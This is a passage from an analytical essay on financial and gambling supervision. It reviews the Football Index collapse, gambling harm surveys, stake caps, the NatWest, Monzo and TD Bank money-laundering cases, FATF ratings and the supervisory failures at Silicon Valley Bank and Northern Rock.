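Inspecting controls can also fail when the product itself is dangerous. BetIndex ran Football Index under a Commission licence from 2015, and let customers buy what it called shares in footballers. A share paid small dividends for up to three years when the player did well, and its owner could sell it to another customer. Legally each share was a bet, but many customers treated it as an investment.

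BetIndex depended on a steady flow of new money. Suppose a firm sells a million shares at £1 each and pays an average of 20p a year on each for three years. It owes its customers £200,000 a year. If it has already spent the original £1 million, it can pay only by selling more shares, which adds to what it owes. In March 2021 BetIndex sharply cut its dividends. The share price collapsed, and the Commission suspended the company's licence within days. Customers had tens of millions of pounds tied up in their bets.

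The government asked a barrister, Malcolm Sheehan, to investigate. He found that BetIndex had not properly explained the product when it applied for its licence, and that the Commission had not looked hard enough at what the company was selling. The Commission had also been slow to act once it had doubts. It asked the FCA whether the product was a financial investment, and Sheehan criticised the FCA for slow and inconsistent answers.

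In January 2020 an outsider sent the Commission a document describing Football Index as a pyramid scheme. The Commission opened a formal review of the licence that May, but the company kept taking money for another ten months. The Commission defended itself by saying that suspending the licence earlier could have caused the collapse it feared.

Full compliance with condition 12.1.1 and code 3.4.3 would not have protected these customers. BetIndex could have verified every customer's age and source of money and telephoned everybody who seemed distressed, and it would still have owed more than it could pay. An inspector had to ask how the product made money to find the fault, which is closer to what a bank supervisor does. The Gambling Commission responded to the inquiry on 22 September 2021, accepting that it had lessons to learn and saying it had started to give more weight to unusual products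 when it assessed risk.

### Enforcement and the harm surveys

The obvious way to judge the whole system is to compare the enforcement record with how many people are harmed by gambling. The usual measure of harm is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a set of nine questions about behaviour and experiences such as betting more than one can afford and borrowing money to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling.

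Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission to clamp down on illegal lotteries* reports that 2.7% of adults reached that score in the Commission's Gambling Survey for Great Britain. The National Audit Office's figure of 395,000 people was under 1% of adults. The difference doesn't show that problem gambling has tripled, because the earlier figure came from health surveys that relied largely on interviews at home, while people mostly complete the new survey online. People may answer more honestly when no interviewer is present, and gamblers may be more willing than others to answer a survey about gambling.

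Even with a single method, the survey is too imprecise to detect the effect of enforcement. It samples around 20,000 adults a year, which gives a margin of error of at least 0.2 percentage points. If a tenth of problem gamblers used operators that the Commission penalised, and the resulting better controls helped one in five of them stop, the national rate would fall from 2.7% to about 2.65%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

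Timing also complicates the comparison. Entain's failings dated from 2019 and 2020, and it paid in 2022. High penalties in a given year therefore reflect controls from two or three years earlier, while the survey covers the past 12 months. The survey also includes people who gamble on unlicensed sites, which the Commission doesn't inspect, and people harmed by operators that follow every rule.

So a rise or fall in problem gambling would not prove whether inspections work. The penalties cannot confirm the survey results either, because they depend on how many operators the Commission visits and how strictly it judges them. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same customers before and after an operator repaired its controls, and comparing them with customers of an operator that had not yet done so. With data from the customers' banks, they could also see whether customers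 had simply moved to another site.

The survey also has critics. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Holds Its Line on Financial Risk Assessments*, reports that the Commission's acting chief executive defended it before foreign regulators in October 2026. The Commission calls it the largest survey of its kind in the world. A large sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't.

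### The case for direct limits

If inspectors can't easily establish whether a control reduces harm, a government may prefer to limit the product. In 2019 the UK government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the roulette-style machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. After its 2023 white paper, *High stakes*, it capped stakes on online slot games at £5 a spin, and at £2 for customers aged 18 to 24. Both online caps took effect in spring 2025.

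A stake cap is easy to inspect because anyone with an account can check it in a minute. It doesn't require the operator to work out who is vulnerable or call profitable customers to suggest they spend less. Slot games are also similar across companies, and Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based regulation is weakest where firms are alike.

A stake cap limits how fast people can lose money. Online slots must take at least 2.5 seconds a spin, so a customer can play at most 1,440 spins an hour, which comes to £7,200 in stakes at £5 a spin. If the game pays back 96% of stakes on average, the expected loss is £288 an hour, or £115 under the £2 cap. William Hill's new customer spent £23,000 in 20 minutes. On a single slot game today, that customer could stake no more than £2,400 in that time, even if nobody at the company noticed.

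Early figures are mixed. AlienWP's summary of the Commission's data compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the caps took effect. Sessions longer than an hour fell by 12%, but revenue from online slots rose by 12%, to £773 million. Total online gambling revenue rose by 7% while the number of active accounts fell slightly, so operators took about 8% more from the average account. Other things also changed during the year, so this comparison can't show what would have happened without the caps.

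The industry's main objection to tighter rules is that they send customers to illegal sites, which have no caps or checks. PoliticsHome reports that Grainne Hurst, head of the Betting and Gaming Council, warned about the black market when she opened an anti-money-laundering conference, while welcoming collaboration with regulators. The worry has some basis. Pierce says that in one year search engines removed 266,667 illegal gambling addresses that the Commission had reported. But that figure depends on how many illegal pages exist and how hard officials look for them, and it doesn't measure how many customers a stake cap drives away.

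Financial risk assessments are a compromise between a fixed limit and the operator's own judgement. The rules would set the spending level at which an online operator must check a customer's finances using data from credit reference agencies, and the operator would decide how to respond. The industry fought the idea for years. Dawson (2026), in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*, reports that in July 2026 the Commission decided to introduce the assessments in stages for high-spending customers.

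Direct limits cannot fully replace inspection. No stake cap would have exposed Football Index, and a criminal can launder money in small bets. Daniel loses £900 a week at his worst, and under the £5 cap he could still expect to lose that much in just over three hours of play. His casino would still need a control to identify him, and the Commission would still need to check that it works.

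## What the record of anti-money-laundering supervision shows

The Gambling Commission can survey people about harm from gambling, but supervisors of banks' anti-money-laundering controls can't measure laundering by surveying criminals, so they depend even more heavily on inspecting the controls themselves. Court papers and official notices describe some of these controls in great detail, including what supervisors knew about them before the controls failed.

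### From customer check to police file

Suppose a jeweller opens a business account and tells her bank that she expects to pay in £20,000 of cash a month. The bank checks her identity, finds out who owns the business and gives her a risk rating, which should determine how closely it watches her. Software then checks her transactions against a set of rules, known as scenarios. If she pays in £90,000 one month, a scenario may raise an alert. An analyst compares the deposit with what the bank knows about her and either closes the alert or passes it on. Counter staff can also report her internally. A designated officer decides whether to file a suspicious activity report.

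In Britain these reports go to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which keeps them in a database that police and tax investigators can search. A bank that suspects a payment but wants to make it can ask the NCA for consent, which protects the bank from prosecution for laundering.

A failure early in this chain weakens every later step. If the bank never asked the jeweller how much cash to expect, the analyst has nothing to compare the £90,000 with. Suppose the bank holds the right information on 70% of launderers, its software flags 70% of those, its analysts report 70% of those, and the police follow up 70% of the reports. Each step looks adequate on its own, but the police pursue only 24% of the launderers.

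A supervisor can't grade a bank by the amount of money laundered through it. Suppose one bank handles £100 million of criminal money and reports £10 million of it, while another handles £5 million and reports £4 million. The first bank has missed £90 million and the second £1 million, but the supervisor sees only the reported amounts and could easily conclude that the first bank was more vigilant.

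Estimates of the total amount laundered don't help supervisors much, because even an exact total would not show which banks the money passed through. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put laundering at 2.7% of the world's economic output, with a range from 2.1% to 4%. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that criminals may launder more than £100 billion a year through Britain or British companies.

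### NatWest: 21 warnings and no report

In December 2021 NatWest became the first bank to receive a criminal sentence under Britain's money laundering regulations. The case concerned one customer, a gold dealer called Fowler Oldfield. According to Cockerill's (2021) sentencing remarks in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, NatWest took the company on in 2011 expecting sales of about £15 million a year and no cash deposits. Over five years Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash. At the peak it paid in up to £1.8 million of cash a day.

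NatWest staff noticed warning signs in Fowler Oldfield's cash deposits. Some of the cash arrived in bin bags that tore under the weight. Staff at one cash centre were troubled by the musty smell of the notes and by how many were Scottish, and they set up a team to watch the deposits. Between November 2013 and June 2016, employees filed 11 internal reports and the bank's software raised 10 alerts. NatWest sent the authorities no suspicious activity reports on Fowler Oldfield until the police told it about their investigation, after which it sent 13.

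Several faults together caused this. The software recorded cash paid in at cash centres as cheques, which had looser rules or none. In December 2013, a month after the large cash deposits began, Fowler Oldfield's risk rating fell from high to low. NatWest could not say for certain why, but the probable cause was a project meant to improve its risk ratings. The bank had just reclassified its customers by industry and re-rated them, changing Fowler Oldfield's label from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores".

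The investigators could not see the customer's rating and relied on the relationship manager, who vouched for the company. Many worked in a new office, also created to improve the bank's controls, where staff prioritized closing alerts within 30 days over investigating them thoroughly. They judged each alert without considering the earlier ones. The software also learned from their decisions, so each alert they dismissed made further alerts less likely.

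Supervisors and consultants had already known about many of these problems in general terms. The regulator had fined the bank over its AML procedures before. In 2011 the accounting firm KPMG found that the bank's software did not monitor high-risk customers more closely than others, and that its customer reviews had gaps. A later review called progress on the customer reviews "negligible", and in mid-2013 the FCA was pressing the bank about its improvement programme. The programme was still unfinished when NatWest dropped Fowler Oldfield. Nobody had connected these known weaknesses to a customer who was exploiting them.

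An inspector could have made the connection, but probably not from a random sample. If a bank has 100,000 business customers and the inspector pulls 50 files at random, the chance of including a particular customer is one in 2,000. A list of the 50 customers whose cash deposits most exceeded what they had told the bank to expect would almost certainly have included Fowler Oldfield.

The overall design of NatWest's monitoring was in line with industry guidance, and the law firm Sidley (2022) drew attention to the FCA's decision to prosecute anyway. A horizontal examination comparing banks' written policies might therefore have placed NatWest in the middle.

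The court also had to quantify the harm. Cockerill started with the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield paid in during the period covered by the charges, then cut it by 40%, mainly because NatWest had failed to monitor the money rather than laundered it. NatWest, which had made a small loss on the customer, was ultimately fined £264.8 million.

### Monzo: controls for a smaller bank

Monzo, an app-based bank, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) fined it £21.1 million for controls that did not keep up with that growth.

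In 2016 an outside consultant judged Monzo's policies "adequate based on the size and complexity of the bank", which may have been right at the time. A year later, FCA supervisors reviewed the bank and found little evidence that it tried to learn what customers wanted their accounts for. They asked how its transaction monitoring could produce meaningful results without that information. Monzo's own compliance staff raised the same problem in 2018 and 2019, and in one report called it a regulatory breach. The bank did not collect the information before August 2020.

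Monzo kept its sign-up checks light because it thought a customer's later transactions would reveal more about crime than an application form, so monitoring would catch what the checks missed. But the monitoring also needed the information that the checks hadn't collected. An analyst who doesn't know whether a customer is a student or a builder can't easily tell whether a £9,000 deposit is odd.

The bank also misjudged some of its own evidence. In early 2019 it stopped requiring new customers to pass an address check because it had decided that the check did not reliably predict crime. But about 20% of existing customers had failed the check, compared with 47% of those the bank then considered higher risk, so the check helped identify higher-risk customers, if imperfectly. Without it, people opened accounts using addresses such as Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street.

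In 2018 Monzo checked 69,685 of its customers against the database of CIFAS, a fraud prevention service, and 8.7% matched. The bank did not start using the service to screen applicants until July 2020.

In June 2020 the FCA again raised concerns, and in August it made Monzo appoint a skilled person, who examined 30 alerts that the bank's staff had not escalated. The skilled person disagreed with the outcome of 14, eight of which should have been escalated. Because the sample is small, the true share of unescalated alerts that needed escalation could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%, assuming the 30 were drawn at random. Even 12% would be high for cases that staff had decided to take no further.

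The FCA also barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo had opened 26,325 such accounts by June 2022 because of technical flaws and human error. Such an order is close to a direct limit on the product, but the bank still needed working controls to obey it.

At Monzo, unlike at NatWest, supervisors found the problem. They saw the central weakness in 2017, before most of the bank's growth, and a supervisory review later established how bad it was. When the FCA wrote to Monzo in December 2017, the bank replied that it was taking appropriate action, but nearly three years passed before the FCA restricted new accounts. The repairs took until November 2024.

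### TD Bank: 92% of transactions unmonitored

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain an adequate AML programme. The charges in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describe a programme that looked adequate on paper, with a qualified officer in charge, written policies and some working controls.

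From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's software did not check 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. It left out most cheques and nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks. Many of these transactions were low-risk, so the figure overstates how much suspicious money the software could have caught. But the bank had never systematically reviewed whether leaving them out was safe.

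Cost was a large part of the reason. Senior executives expected budgets to stay flat from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". Between 2014 and late 2022 the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, states in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review in 2018. Customers whose accounts staff had asked to close received more than $5 billion while the requests were pending.

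Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who deposited cash at the counter, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, into accounts in other people's names. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed the reports that American law requires for large cash deposits. An inspector who only counted the reports would have found them on file, but in over 500 of them the bank failed to name Sze as the person handing over the money.

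Supervisors had been finding fault with TD Bank's monitoring for a decade. Their findings were correct, but none led to a fix. In 2013 FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, penalised the bank for missing a Ponzi scheme, and the OCC told it to develop procedures for adding monitoring scenarios. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to watch high-risk customers more closely, and in 2018 it criticised delays to the bank's technology projects.

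Investigators outside the supervisory system exposed much of the laundering. The bank did not report the second network until law enforcement alerted it, by which time nearly $120 million had passed through its accounts. It did not discover how its own employees had helped the third until police arrested one of them in October 2023. The gap in the software came to light in mid-2023, when the bank was preparing to replace its monitoring system and found that the new one would cover far more transactions. According to FinCEN, executives saw at least four presentations comparing the two systems but did not tell regulators, and the bank began to reduce the risk only after one regulator learned of the gap.

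In American Banker's *TD money-laundering scandal puts supervision back under the microscope*, banking consultant Karen Petrou said that examiners should have detected the warning signs years earlier, and that by the time they acted, the bank was too big for them to threaten it with closure. The record partly supports her. Examiners had spotted specific weaknesses but apparently missed that most transactions bypassed the software. They could have found this by taking a list of every transaction type the bank processed and asking which ones the software received.

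TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department about $1.9 billion. The OCC capped the bank's US assets at their September 2024 level, a penalty that removes the reward for growing faster than its anti-money-laundering controls.

### What banks told their supervisors

In the Monzo and TD Bank cases, supervisors received assurances that turned out to be wrong or misleading:

| What the bank told its supervisor | What was true |
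|---|---|
| Monzo, January 2018: it carried out standard and enhanced checks on all customers before they could transact | The skilled person later examined 14 files on higher-risk customers and found no evidence of enhanced checks in any |
| Monzo, July 2020: it had controls to detect people opening a second account | It had accepted 4,213 active customers more than once, and two of those it had earlier removed over financial crime had active accounts again |
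| TD Bank, 2017 to 2019: it was developing scenarios for high-risk customers | It paused the work in 2016 and again in 2017, and never introduced them |
| TD Bank, July 2021: it used scenarios to monitor Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals | The scenarios required more than $10,000 in or $9,000 out within five days, but Zelle capped customers at $10,000 in 30 days |

The bankers who gave these assurances may have believed them. TD Bank's annual assessments wrongly recorded that its software covered domestic transfers, because nobody had tested which transactions reached it. In each case, someone could have found the error by checking files, settings or data, sometimes in an afternoon, and finding the Zelle fault required only comparing two numbers.

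Three scandals can't show how often AML supervision fails, because when a supervisor finds a weak control and the bank fixes it, usually nobody publishes the case. The FCA said in 2025 that it had fined banks ten times in four years for failings in financial crime controls. These fines show that such failings are not isolated, but they don't give a failure rate.

### A measured gap between rules and results

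FATF, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, grades countries on technical compliance and effectiveness. Its assessors grade technical compliance by checking a country's laws and institutions against 40 recommendations. They grade effectiveness by rating how far the country achieves each of 11 outcomes, such as whether banks apply their controls properly and whether investigators use financial intelligence. The rating for each outcome is high, substantial, moderate or low. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists both sets of grades.

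FATF's 2022 review found that technical compliance across countries had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but effectiveness was only 21%, according to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site. FST Media reported that the same review found many countries still struggled to investigate and prosecute major cross-border cases. More recently, the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis quoted a FATF annual report that puts technical compliance above 75% in every major area of FATF's work. But in 2025 FATF found major or structural deficiencies in how nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed prosecute terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

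The two scores measure different things on different scales, so the gap of 55 percentage points has no exact meaning. A country can also pass a law in a year, but it needs longer to build a competent team of investigators. Still, the pattern matches the results of the covert tests of shell-company sellers, in which written rules predicted behaviour poorly.

Britain's results in its last full evaluation, in 2018, were among the best of any country. Its weakest grades, all "moderate", were for supervision, firms' preventive controls and the use of financial intelligence, the parts of the system that failed at NatWest.

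FATF's effectiveness grade comes closer to measuring results than a review of laws does, but it mostly measures how the system operates. Assessors look at prosecutions, confiscations, case files and interviews, and can't observe how much laundering the system prevents. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that governments had made little attempt to evaluate how far AML policy achieves its goals.

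FATF has begun a new round of evaluations that puts more weight on effectiveness. It published the first two reports in December 2025. Members adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February (FATF, 2026) and on Canada and Türkiye in June. Each country now also gets a list of actions with deadlines, according to FATF (2026)'s summary of the June meeting. FATF has borrowed this tool from bank supervision, where the NatWest and TD Bank cases show that deadlines have little effect if nobody enforces them.

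### Reports, costs and recovered money

The NCA counted about 573,000 suspicious activity reports from British firms in 2019–20 and about 872,000 in 2023–24, most of them from banks. The increase can't show whether banks became better at spotting crime or filed more reports because they feared fines, as in Takáts's model of defensive reporting.

There is less evidence on the quality of reports. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, studied a sample of British reports that asked for consent and found that around 15% did not meet the legal test for suspicion. In 2017 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that authorities in the EU investigated about 10% of reports further. In the hypothetical chain above, cutting police follow-up from 70% to 10% would leave the police pursuing about 3% of launderers, even if the banks' work stayed the same.

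A report among the 90% that get no immediate follow-up may still give a detective an address or a telephone number months later. But banks rarely learn which of their reports were useful, so they can't easily adjust their scenarios to produce more of them.

Financial crime controls are expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated in 2023 that British financial firms spend £34.2 billion a year on fighting financial crime, but that figure covers more than money laundering, and the company sells compliance software, so it has reasons to publish a high number. NatWest's own figures are more reliable. Its parent group planned to spend more than £1 billion on financial crime controls between 2021 and 2025, and about 5,000 of its employees, roughly 8%, worked on them.

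The Home Office reported that authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland recovered about £243 million from criminals in 2023–24. One banking group planned to spend roughly £200 million a year, more than four-fifths of that amount.

### Does any of this reduce crime?

Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, made the best-known case that anti-money-laundering policy has little effect on criminal finances. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), he estimated that governments recover about $3 billion of roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, or about 0.1%, and that compliance costs businesses more than a hundred times the amount recovered. Pol blames a system that defines success as compliance, in which governments add rules and assessors check for them, but nobody has to show an effect on crime.

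His inputs are rough, but even large errors in them would not change his conclusion about recoveries. If criminals earned half as much as he assumed, the share of proceeds recovered would be 0.2%. If governments also recovered ten times as much as he assumed, it would be 2%.

The weak point is inferring the effect on crime from the amount of money recovered. A burglar alarm is useful if it keeps burglars away, even if it never leads to an arrest. AML controls may similarly deter some crime by making the profits harder to spend, or make laundering more expensive. Suppose professional launderers charge 10%, but would charge 5% if banks made no checks. On $3 trillion, the difference would cost other criminals $150 billion a year, 50 times what Pol counts as recovered. The real difference is unknown and could be close to zero, and the money would go to launderers, who are criminals too. Reports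 also help police solve crimes without recovering any money, which Pol's ratio doesn't count.

Displacement complicates the case both for and against anti-money-laundering controls. Sze tried to launder money through numerous banks and told investigators that TD Bank was by far the most permissive. About $470 million of the $653 million he laundered went through it. Other banks' controls evidently had some effect on him, which a count of recovered money would miss, but they mainly sent him to TD Bank. A supervisor who compared those other banks before and after they tightened their controls would record a success, even if the total amount laundered had not changed.

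Pol's figures are strong evidence that AML policy confiscates very little, but only weak evidence about how much crime it deters. His critics describe a plausible way the policy could deter crime, but they haven't measured the size of the effect. That gap is remarkable after decades of the policy and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and it limits what supervisors can conclude from inspecting a bank.

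Supervisors can partly measure outcomes through fraud, because victims usually notice it and complain. By 2020, outside data suggested that Monzo was receiving a larger share of reported fraudulent payments than its share of British current accounts. This warning was based on results rather than paperwork, and supervisors can compare the same measure across banks. But it covers only crimes that victims report, so supervisors would have learned little from it about Fowler Oldfield's cash.

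### Judging programmes by effectiveness

Several governments now say they want AML programmes to be effective, not just complete. In a 2020 AML law, the US Congress told banks to focus more on higher-risk customers. In July 2024 FinCEN proposed requiring programmes to be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed", though effectiveness is harder to test than to require.

In October 2025, American regulators also tried to reduce paperwork by telling banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This frees analysts to spend time on serious cases but leaves inspectors with less evidence. At NatWest, the records of 19 investigations showed that investigators never questioned the customer's change of business. Without such records, a bank could hide the same failure or never learn of it.

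The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against TD Bank requires an independent consultant to review the whole AML programme and give written conclusions about the effectiveness of each component. The bank proposes the consultant, but the OCC can object, and the OCC receives the report at the same time as the board. The bank also needs the OCC's clearance before it adds riskier products. If this requirement had been in place earlier, someone would have had to look at the Zelle thresholds before the launch.

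The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), based in Frankfurt, started work in July 2025. Until now, national authorities have supervised banks' AML controls, with very uneven results. AMLA will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders. AMLP Forum, a network for compliance professionals, reports that AMLA has been collecting data from banks to test its risk models before direct supervision begins in 2028. The models score a firm's exposure to laundering and the quality of its controls separately, so they can distinguish a risky bank with good controls from a safe bank with poor ones. Because much of the data comes from the banks themselves, AMLA will also need to test what it receives. TD Bank, for example, would presumably have reported that it monitored domestic transfers if it had filled in such a return.

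Britain is changing who inspects firms and what firms report. In October 2025 the government said it would make the FCA responsible for AML supervision of lawyers, accountants and company-formation firms, replacing more than 20 professional bodies, many of which also represent the firms they supervise. The change needs legislation. In July 2025, the limit below which banks can carry out many suspicious transactions without first asking the NCA for consent rose from £1,000 to £3,000. That should cut the number of low-value requests, so a fall in reports would be a sign that the reform was working rather than that banks had stopped looking. FATF's assessors are due back in Britain in 2027.

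## What reviews of failed banks show

Most communication between a bank and its supervisors is kept secret. When a bank fails, officials sometimes publish the supervisors' letters and ratings, which show what supervisors noticed about the bank's controls, when they noticed it and what they did next.

### What a post-mortem can establish

Since 1991, American law has required a bank supervisor's inspector general to investigate and report on any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, currently more than $50 million. Tarullo points out that nearly all of these reports concern small banks, because governments usually rescue large ones. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic in the spring of 2023 gave the public its first detailed view of how officials supervise bigger American banks. The Federal Reserve also released many of its confidential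 letters to Silicon Valley Bank.

Reviewers know that the bank failed, which makes supervisors' patience look like negligence. Suppose supervisors warn 50 banks about their liquidity planning and give each a year to improve. If 49 improve and one fails, the review of the failed bank will criticise the year's delay, and nobody will review the other 49. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review of Silicon Valley Bank acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. Staff also had less than seven weeks to complete that review.

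Those staff had not supervised the bank directly, but the Federal Reserve was judging itself. Michael Barr, who ordered the review, had become the Fed's vice chair for supervision in July 2022, and the reviewers put part of the blame on policies adopted before he arrived. Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to go easy on banks, which may be true but also gives them an excuse for the failure. The dated letters and ratings are harder to slant than the interviews. But Tarullo notes that the reports contain little about supervisors' discussions with each other, so readers often can't tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and was overruled.

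A post-mortem also can't show how many failures supervisors prevented. Comparisons with surviving banks help a little. Knowing that a failed bank had three times as many unresolved faults as its peers is more informative than knowing that it had 31.

### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. As investment in technology companies surged, its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Its customers kept large balances, so 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. Uninsured depositors have much more reason than insured ones to rush to withdraw their money from a weak bank.

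The bank put much of this money into long-dated bonds backed by the US government. These had almost no risk of default, but they would lose value if interest rates rose, because new bonds would then pay more. The portfolio had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage point rise in rates cut its value by about 6%. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by three-quarters of a point at four meetings.

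The rules let the bank leave most of these losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds, so its capital stayed well above the minimum. At the end of 2022 it reported equity of $15 billion, but Tarullo reports that the figure would have been minus $3 billion with the bonds valued at market prices.

Meanwhile, start-ups were raising less money and spending their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day.

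### Thirty-one open findings

American supervisors tell a bank to fix a problem by issuing a formal written criticism called a "matter requiring attention", which carries no immediate penalty. They use a "matter requiring immediate attention" for more urgent problems. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, they can lower its rating or take enforcement action.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 of these findings open when it failed, about triple the number at its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. So its supervisors had not been idle, and they had correctly identified it as badly run. But the list in the Federal Reserve's account of its supervision shows where their attention had gone:

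| Subject of the open findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Information technology, data and cybersecurity | 13 |
| Liquidity planning and oversight | 6 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
| Capital and lending procedures | 3 |
| Vendors and other third parties | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest rate models | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Only seven of the 31 findings concerned liquidity or interest rates, the two risks that caused the bank to fail. All seven were about how the bank planned for, measured or oversaw those risks. None required it to hold more cash or fewer long-dated bonds. Fifteen of the findings had been open for more than a year, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

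### Examining the plan more than the liquidity

In the autumn of 2021, a new team of supervisors examined how Silicon Valley Bank managed its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it). They assessed these practices separately from the amount of liquidity the bank had. They found basic faults in its stress tests, limits and plan for raising money in an emergency, and issued six findings.

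These findings about the bank's controls were sound, and one of them led to direct evidence about the risk itself. The bank had to redesign its stress test, which estimates how much money would leave in a crisis and whether the bank could raise enough cash to cover it. From July 2022 the new test repeatedly showed that the bank could not, and by the end of August the 30-day shortfall was roughly $18 billion.

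The supervisors did not act on that evidence. They and the bank both called the 30-day shortfall "operational", reasoning that the bank owned plenty of good bonds and only lacked arrangements for turning them into cash quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) concludes that the bank was apparently breaking a liquidity rule. Yet in August 2022 the supervisors told the bank that its liquidity was sufficient, and in early 2023 they were still raising concerns only about how the bank managed liquidity.

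The bank then changed the test's assumptions in October 2022, which cut the cash it needed for 30 days by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about this and planned to look at it in 2023. Six months earlier, the bank had made a similar change to its interest-rate model. The model showed that the bank was breaching its own limit on long-term risk, so the bank assumed that depositors would stay longer, which made their deposits look like a better match for its long-dated bonds. This did not reduce the bank's risk, just as Daniel's casino would not reduce its risk by raising the £2,000 trigger to clear its queue of flagged accounts. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign.

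Supervisors had even less excuse for missing the interest rate risk, since the bank had breached its limit on that risk on and off since 2017. They noted weaknesses in this area in 2020 and 2021 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* says the inspector general criticised supervisors for never carrying out a review of interest rate risk, despite warnings about rising rates. According to Tarullo, the inspector general observed that supervisors seemed reassured by the bonds' high credit quality.

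Some standard measures were also misleading. One common measure for regional banks compared "core" deposits with total assets, and Silicon Valley Bank looked stable on it because its large, uninsured accounts counted as core. Comparing the bank with other large banks might have exposed the problem, but the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that the 2022 horizontal examination of liquidity did not include Silicon Valley Bank.

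### How slowly findings became action

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | The bank was growing very fast and its risk management was reactive | Rated liquidity 1 and everything else 2 |
| November 2021 | Its liquidity planning had basic faults | Issued six findings and postponed new ratings |
| April 2022 | Its chief risk officer had left | Chose not to cite a breach of the rules, because the bank was looking for a replacement |
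| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were inadequate | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | It was failing its own liquidity stress test | Lowered its overall rating to 3 but still rated its liquidity satisfactory |
| November 2022 | Its interest rate models were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year | Wrote a memo to senior officials |
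| March 2023 | The bank was failing | Had still not delivered an enforcement agreement |

Silicon Valley Bank had a composite CAMELS rating of 2 for years, but supervisors had lowered it to 3 by the time the bank failed. A new supervisory team considered lowering the bank's governance rating in the autumn of 2021, but decided it needed more support for a downgrade because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The extra examination and approvals took until August 2022. Supervisors then started drafting an informal enforcement agreement, which they were still revising when the bank collapsed more than seven months later.

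Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the report by the central bank's Office of Inspector General, also finds that supervision did not keep pace with Silicon Valley Bank's growth. Between 2017 and 2020, the hours supervisors scheduled for the bank fell by more than 40%, partly because of the pandemic. Officials oversaw regional banks more lightly than large ones, and in 2018 they had doubled the threshold for counting as a large bank to $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank grew so fast that it needed large-bank supervision before its new supervisory team was ready.

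Policy probably added to the delay. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* attributes it to a greater burden of proof for supervisors and an emphasis on reducing the burden on banks. Supervisors had no written policy to hold back, but in 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. They could see that the bank was badly run but spent a year collecting enough evidence to prove it, which is the problem that Eisenbach and colleagues describe in theory.

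The Federal Reserve also reviews its own supervisors. Its head office in Washington appears to have judged the process too when it rated the San Francisco branch's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the planning and ability of the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank.

### Northern Rock

In September 2007, customers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks before the PRA and the FCA replaced it, asked its internal auditors what had gone wrong, and they reported in March 2008.

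The House of Commons Treasury Committee found that retail deposits supplied about 63% of the bank's funding in 1997 but only about 22% by the end of 2006. The bank borrowed the rest in financial markets, largely by selling bonds backed by its mortgages. When those markets seized up in August 2007, it could not replace this borrowing as it fell due.

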